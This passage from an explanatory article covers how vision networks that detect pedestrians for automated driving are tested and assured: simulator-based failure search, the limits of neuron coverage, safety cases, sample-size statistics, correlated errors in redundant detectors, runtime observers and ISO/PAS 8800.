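All these methods start from existing images. A simulator such as CARLA, an open-source program for driving research, can instead create the whole scene. In Pohl and his co-authors' set-up, AI agents drive the simulated vehicles. The simulator provides each vehicle's true state, and the agents output what they perceived and estimated. A detector program compares the two and records conflicts such as collisions.

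An optimiser can turn simulator testing into a search by changing the scene after each run. It might vary when a pedestrian steps into the road and how fast she walks, and keep the changes that reduce the smallest distance between her and the car. Every scene comes with a correct label, and the search can target dangerous situations instead of odd network outputs, since a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds her in the next may cause no danger. But a failure in CARLA may be due to the simulator's graphics, so the team has to check whether it also occurs with a real camera.

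### What the tests cost

Heinzemann, Schwalbe and Woehrle warn that these methods can be demanding to integrate into a testing workflow. Differential testing and image transformations require several runs of a network for every original test image. Concolic testing and fuzzing run an optimisation for each image, with no guarantee of reaching the coverage goal. Because each new test depends on earlier results, the tools also need tight integration with the rest of the workflow.

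The extra computing is probably the least serious of these problems. Pei and colleagues measured about 120 milliseconds for a prediction and its gradient in VGG16 on a graphics card of the time. With three networks of that size and 50 steps per image, 10,000 starting images would take one machine about 50 hours, compared with up to seven days to train the network once. Engineers' time is harder to save because someone has to decide which of several thousand disagreements are real failures, which are duplicates and which show impossible scenes.

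The lack of a guarantee matters more if a team uses coverage to decide when to stop testing. Pei and colleagues left the fully connected layers out of one experiment because some neurons there were very hard to activate. In the remaining layers of the driving networks, DeepXplore reached 100 per cent coverage in 10 to 12 seconds, starting from only 12 images. A team that stopped at full coverage would have tested very little, or might never have stopped if it had included all layers.

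### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

Pei and colleagues offered some evidence that coverage helps. In three runs on handwritten digits, they compared DeepXplore with and without the coverage term in its objective. The term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and increased the average pixel distance between generated and original images by 7 to 30 per cent. They took the greater distance as a sign of diversity, but the program could only make these images brighter or darker, so it mostly reflects a stronger change in brightness. The number of disagreements fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which they attributed to the program searching for different kinds of errors instead of repeating the same one.

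Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption on a much larger scale. To two standard adversarial attacks, which look for small changes to an image that make a network err, they added a term that rewards more even activation across neurons. This term tends to raise coverage, and they varied its weight from 0 to 100,000. This gave them 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles.

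There were 64 results, one for each combination of network, attack and one of four activation thresholds. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of successful attacks in only two of them, and a negative correlation in 33. For the steering networks, no correlation was stronger than 0.45 in either direction. Average attack success fell from 65 per cent without the extra term to 35 per cent at its highest weight. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images and with errors concentrated in a few classes.

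Some of this decline is to be expected, because a program that optimizes for two goals has less freedom to optimize for either. The study also counts only successful adversarial attacks as defects, so it does not measure how well a test set reveals other failures, such as a detector missing pedestrians in ordinary rain. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, without calling it useless, and their results support that warning well.

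In their measurements, coverage also depended heavily on the threshold. Averaged over the eight networks, the unmodified test images covered 86 per cent of the neurons at a threshold of 0, but only 23 per cent at 0.2 and 1 per cent at 0.75. A requirement such as "at least 80 per cent neuron coverage" therefore means little unless it also specifies the threshold and how to scale the outputs.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the apparent success of coverage at finding faults in earlier work mainly to the adversarial search that produced the tests. Such a search will find some errors whether or not it also measures neuron coverage. Guo and colleagues, who reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, still list the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

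Several of the survey's authors had already questioned neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation* (Abrecht, Akila and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors included Houben, Heinzemann and Woehrle, argued from experiments with image networks that the existing metrics could not show that test data were sufficient. "Formal Testing", which Heinzemann and Woehrle signed seven months later, lists neuron coverage without this warning, which a reader looking for a method would have needed, and says only that valuable coverage goals are hard to identify.

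### Pairs of neurons and whole layers

*The Good and the Bad* (Gannamaneni, Akila, Heinzemann and Woehrle, 2022), a chapter in the book version of the survey, uses an example to show the advantages of pairwise coverage over simple neuron coverage. Two of its authors also worked on the survey's testing section. As with images A and B above, pairwise coverage can reveal gaps that simple neuron coverage misses. But the number of combinations to cover grows quickly. A network with n neurons has 2n(n − 1) on/off combinations of pairs, so one of Pei and colleagues' driving networks, with 1,560 neurons, has about 4.9 million. Many of them may be impossible, and there are too many to check one by one.

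Gannamaneni and colleagues also show that neuron coverage has an upper limit when all test images come from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. Some neurons may respond only to inputs that never occur there. If a test set reaches only 85 per cent coverage, the team cannot tell whether images from the domain cannot activate the remaining neurons or whether it has overlooked important scenes. Aiming for 100 per cent could fill the test set with images that no camera on the road would take. Coverage is therefore a poor criterion for deciding when to stop testing, even for a team with plenty of time.

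Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) responded to the weak correlation between neuron coverage and test quality with a different criterion, NLC, which they presented at a software engineering conference in 2023. It has no activation threshold. Instead, it measures how widely the outputs of a layer vary across the test set, and how the outputs of different neurons vary together. For a layer l with m neurons,

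NLCₗ = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs, or the variance if i = j. The total is the sum over all layers. A higher value should indicate a more varied test set.

Kim and colleagues found a basic problem with this measure, which is that adding tests can lower coverage. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduces the variance, and therefore the coverage, to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

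Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by ignoring any test that does not raise the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If ±10 come first, the program ignores ±5 and the value stays at 100. If ±5 come first, the value is 25 and rises to 62.5 when ±10 are added. Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard image test sets 20 times each and ran them through three networks. The lowest value was up to 4.22 per cent below the highest for the small images of CIFAR-10, and up to 10.42 per cent below it for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

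NLC also has no maximum, so a team has no equivalent of 100 per cent at which to stop. The last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined, although NLC is supposed to take every layer into account. They suggest reporting each layer separately and judging criteria by how well they expose real or deliberately planted faults.

They accept that NLC can guide a program that generates tests, where a rough signal is enough. This seems a sensible use of neuron-based measures in general, provided that someone compares the results with those of a search that ignores coverage. Features of the scene are more useful for choosing a test set, because engineers can act on a gap. Heinzemann, in *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, concludes that perception networks need several diverse test sets, each with a specific purpose.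 For the pedestrian detector, one set might contain random frames from the streets where the car will drive, another might contain rare combinations of lighting, distance and clothing, and a third might contain failures that search programs have found. The team should report the results for each set separately, because the failure rate on images selected for causing failures cannot be used to estimate the rate on an ordinary street.

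## From test results to a safety case for automated driving

Someone has to decide whether the results of proofs, coverage measurements and failure searches together justify putting a detector in a car. In their closing discussion, Houben and colleagues write that the methods they reviewed, most of which address a single weakness, "alone will not provide safe ML systems". They expect the same of future extensions. Their reason is that complex real-world situations are hard to quantify.

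Houben and colleagues name three further steps. Engineers need to gain practical experience with the methods to gather evidence, build a tight safety argument from that evidence, and test whether the argument holds in varied situations. The survey does not build such an argument.

Safety engineers call this kind of argument a safety case or assurance case. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which describes an assurance case as an auditable document that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions.

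### A small safety case for the pedestrian detector

The survey cites an earlier review by Schwalbe and Schels, *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2020), which divides safety assurance into four phases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues summarise these phases in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). The requirements should address representative data, scenario coverage, robustness and fault tolerance. During development, engineers make the network more robust and account for its uncertainty. Verification relies mainly on formal checks with solvers, and validation looks for missing requirements and test cases. Schwalbe thus gave solvers a larger role in 2020 than in the verification chapter a year later.

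A small safety case for the pedestrian detector could start from the top claim that, in city traffic at up to 50 kilometres per hour, the detector misses pedestrians so rarely that the remaining risk is acceptable. The table breaks this claim into sub-claims, and the figures it gives as evidence are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 relevant pedestrians | Test set: no misses in 30,000 independent images | Whether next year's streets, clothes and weather resemble the test images |
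| Tiny changes in colour values do not make it lose a pedestrian | Local proofs around 1,000 labelled photographs | Whether the same holds around any other photograph |
| The tests include the conditions in which the car will drive | Coverage: at least 200 images for each of 36 combinations of lighting, distance, clothing and occlusion | Whether features missing from the list matter |
| Engineers have found the serious weaknesses | Failure search: no new kind of failure in the last 100,000 simulator runs | Whether a different search, or a real camera, would reveal more |

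The case also needs a fifth sub-claim, that the requirements are adequate. Perhaps 1 in 10,000 is too many, or the brakes need an earlier warning than the contract guarantees. None of the four results supports this sub-claim, because they all take the requirements as given.

The test-set result is an average, so it can hide a higher miss rate in a small group of images, even though it looks like the strongest evidence. Suppose that 300 of the 30,000 images show people in dark clothes at night. Even with no misses among them, the team can only support a miss rate below about 1 in 100 for these people. The coverage figures would show how few such images there are, and a failure search could focus on them. The local proofs probably add the least because they cover only tiny neighbourhoods, but within those they rule out failures that sampling could miss.

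Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking function for pedestrians on rural roads. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. A radar first finds an object on a collision course, then a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The team followed AMLAS, a University of York method for machine-learning safety cases, which calls for 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. They relied on testing because it was much more mature than formal verification for such networks. They tested a fixed grid of scenarios and considered guided search a useful later addition.

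The requirements include 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres. They also state that the network may miss a pedestrian in at most one of five consecutive images in 99 per cent of such sequences. A network that missed 7 per cent of images at random would achieve this in only about 96 per cent of sequences, and real misses tend to cluster because consecutive images look alike. A good score on single images is therefore not enough to show that the car will brake in time. Even with this documentation, Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

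### The price of a low failure rate

Where does the figure of 30,000 images come from? If the detector fails on each independent image with probability p, it passes N images without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To support a failure rate below p at 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05:

N ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

For p = 1/10,000, the team needs about 30,000 images, or about 47,000 if the detector fails once during the test. A camera that takes 25 images per second records 30,000 in 20 minutes, but these images show the same few streets and people, so they are far from independent.

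In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, the second chapter of the book that contains the survey, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) extended this calculation to fatal accidents. They started from Germany's 2019 rate of four traffic deaths per billion kilometres and asked how many labelled images would be needed to show directly that a perception system is safer than a human driver.

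| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Images per kilometre | 100 | 1,000 |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3 | 9.2 |
| Factor for being safer than human drivers | 10 | 100 |
| Factor for perception's share of the risk | 2 | 10 |
| Images needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

Labelling would cost between 1.16 trillion and about 518,000 trillion euros, at 5 to 90 minutes of work per image. For comparison, Germany's gross domestic product in 2019 was 3.5 trillion euros. (The chapter's text gives the higher cost as 51,800 trillion, but its table shows ten times as much.)

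Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that several of the factors are guesses. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the number of images by a factor of about 100, but the low estimate would still be 15 billion. They conclude that direct evidence without further assumptions is largely infeasible. Indirect arguments remain possible, as long as engineers carefully check the assumptions behind them.

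### Two detectors instead of one

One such argument uses redundancy. If two detectors fail independently, each with probability p, both fail together with probability p². The team can then test each detector against a much less demanding target. In the low estimate, the total falls from 1.5 trillion images to 52.2 million, which a large company could conceivably label.

The saving depends almost entirely on independence. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both detectors fail is approximately

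ρp + p²

Suppose each of two detectors misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million cases. With a correlation of only 0.01, this happens about once in a million cases. With a correlation of 0.6, it happens about once in 17,000, and the second detector catches only 40 per cent of the pedestrians the first one misses.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of this size. Pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 when trained on the same images and 0.58 when trained on separate ones. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the values were about 0.73 and 0.65. Changing the network's design made hardly any difference. In another experiment, five networks each received views of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a rough stand-in for different sensors, and the average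 correlation fell to about 0.25.

The researchers also added a training term that penalised shared errors. A moderate weight on this term improved the joint accuracy of two letter networks by almost one percentage point. At the highest weight, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91 to 72 per cent. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as many images as the original test, so a team cannot reduce the number of images it needs by measuring independence first.

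These experiments used toy images, and the errors of a camera and a radar may well be more independent in traffic. But a team that multiplies two failure rates in its safety case assumes that the failures are independent, which it probably cannot prove.

### Testing a supplier's detector

A carmaker may buy its detector from a supplier who keeps the weights secret. The carmaker's engineers then cannot run a proof tool on the detector or measure its neuron coverage. They can still use labelled test sets, transformed images and simulator searches, so most of the small safety case still holds. The sampling method of Hashemi and colleagues could partly replace the local proofs, since it works from the network's outputs.

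Much of "Black Box Methods" is about attackers who copy a model or find out which data it learned from. A surrogate model is more useful for a safety case. To build one, engineers send many images to the black box and train a second network on the answers. If the black box returns scores as well as final decisions, the second network can learn from those too, a technique called distillation. Engineers can then use the surrogate for any method that requires access to a network's weights.

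A proof about a surrogate network guarantees nothing about the supplier's detector it stands in for, even if the two almost always agree. Suppose they agree on 99.9 per cent of images, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 image out of 10,000. They then disagree ten times as often as the detector fails, so the surrogate could be right in every case where the detector is wrong. A failure found on the surrogate is more useful, because engineers can send the same image to the real detector and see whether it fails too.

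### Watching the detector on the road

All the evidence described so far comes from before the car goes on sale. Observers can add evidence during operation because they check a network's inputs and outputs from outside. Löhdefink and Rosenzweig describe two types of observer.

A model-explaining observer changes the input and measures how the output changes. For example, it might replace parts of an image with generated patches until the detector no longer reports a pedestrian. The replaced region probably caused the detection. If a very small change has a drastic effect, something may be misleading the network. This method requires running the network many times per image, so it is better suited to the laboratory than to a moving car.

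An anomaly-detecting observer leaves the input alone and looks for unusual inputs, outputs or combinations of the two. It can compare recent images with the training images using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random training images, y and y′ are random live images, E is the average, and k measures how similar two images are. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, one set of values has to move to match the other. If three training images have brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and three live images have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the distance is 0.3.

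Such a distance can indicate that the car has entered heavy fog, but it hardly changes when one unusual person appears in an otherwise ordinary street. A large distance also does not prove that the detector is failing. The team has to measure how many real failures an observer catches and how often it raises a false alarm before it can count as evidence.

The safety case also has to specify what happens after a warning. SMIRK has an observer that rejects detections unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for an animal or a traffic cone. The observer could also reject a real pedestrian who looks unusual, so reducing unnecessary braking may increase the risk of missing a pedestrian.

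Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, give observers a central role. They do not yet expect formal proofs for complex AI systems, and they note that retraining a network invalidates earlier proofs and validation results. Because many of the engineers' assumptions are expressed only in their choice of training data, Ullrich and colleagues want engineers to keep checking whether live data still match the training data. This makes sense for slow changes such as new vehicle types, but it cannot replace testing before release.

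### What the standards require

KI Absicherung presented its safety argument in Berlin on 23 June 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, the project's core result was an industry consensus on how to build such an argument systematically from evidence. That consensus is useful, but it does not establish that any particular detector is safe. The partners also planned to take their results to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* explains that where the AI cannot fully meet the safety requirements, the argument should show the remaining risks openly.

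ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector missing a person in low sun. Borg and colleagues describe a process in which verification checks the system in known hazardous scenarios, while validation looks for unknown ones and estimates how likely the car is to meet them. If the remaining risk is too high, engineers change the function and repeat the process. In the small safety case, verification would use a test set of partly hidden pedestrians, and validation would use an open-ended simulator search.

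The standard also calls for acceptance criteria, for example that the automated function be no riskier than a competent human driver. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains how engineers turn these criteria into measurable targets for each class of scenario, with a stated statistical confidence. Such narrow targets are much more realistic than a direct test for fatal accidents, given the numbers in the redundancy chapter. But the engineers then have to argue that their scenario classes cover the driving conditions and that meeting the targets keeps the total risk acceptable.

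*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 defines both verification and validation as confirmation through objective evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says engineers must validate the quality and coverage of training and test data, among other things, and adds monitoring during operation. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks, but finds that existing standards still do not cover all the limitations of DNNs. ISO/PAS 8800 recommends measures including redundancy and robustness testing, but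 a team that uses redundancy still has to deal with the correlated errors that Gottschalk and colleagues measured.

### Risks that do not come from AI

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that a team has already analysed the whole vehicle and written requirements for it. In *What's Really Different with AI*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) criticise the lack of guidance on how to connect those requirements to the performance of an AI component. They also argue that engineers should separate the risks of AI from the risks of driving in an open world, where nobody can foresee every situation.

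In their example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car keeps its lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. The cause is a gap in the specification, which doesn't say that hidden areas may contain people. A hand-written program with the same gap would make the same mistake. If the team uses machine learning, it also has to include labelled hidden areas in the training data.

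This is the same problem as the child behind the van, whom the detector may miss without breaching its contract. No proof or coverage figure for the detector would solve it, because the car has to slow down before anyone is visible. Nolte and colleagues are right that a safety case should start with the car's behaviour. The separation is harder to maintain for the detector itself, because engineers use a DNN when they cannot specify what a pedestrian looks like.

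A second German project, Safe AI Engineering, is working on the link between vehicle requirements and AI components. It builds on KI Absicherung and runs from March 2025 to February 2028, with 24 partners and a budget of 34.5 million euros. It again uses pedestrian detection, in three use cases that progress from static scenes to complex traffic, as DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* describes. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS are writing the safety requirements as contracts and developing a way to quantify how far a component fulfils them, according to the institute's *Safe AI Engineering*. The project chose the question "Are we Ready for Safe AI in Real-World Use?" for its midterm event in Hannover on 16 September 2026, according to IAA Transportation's *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event*.
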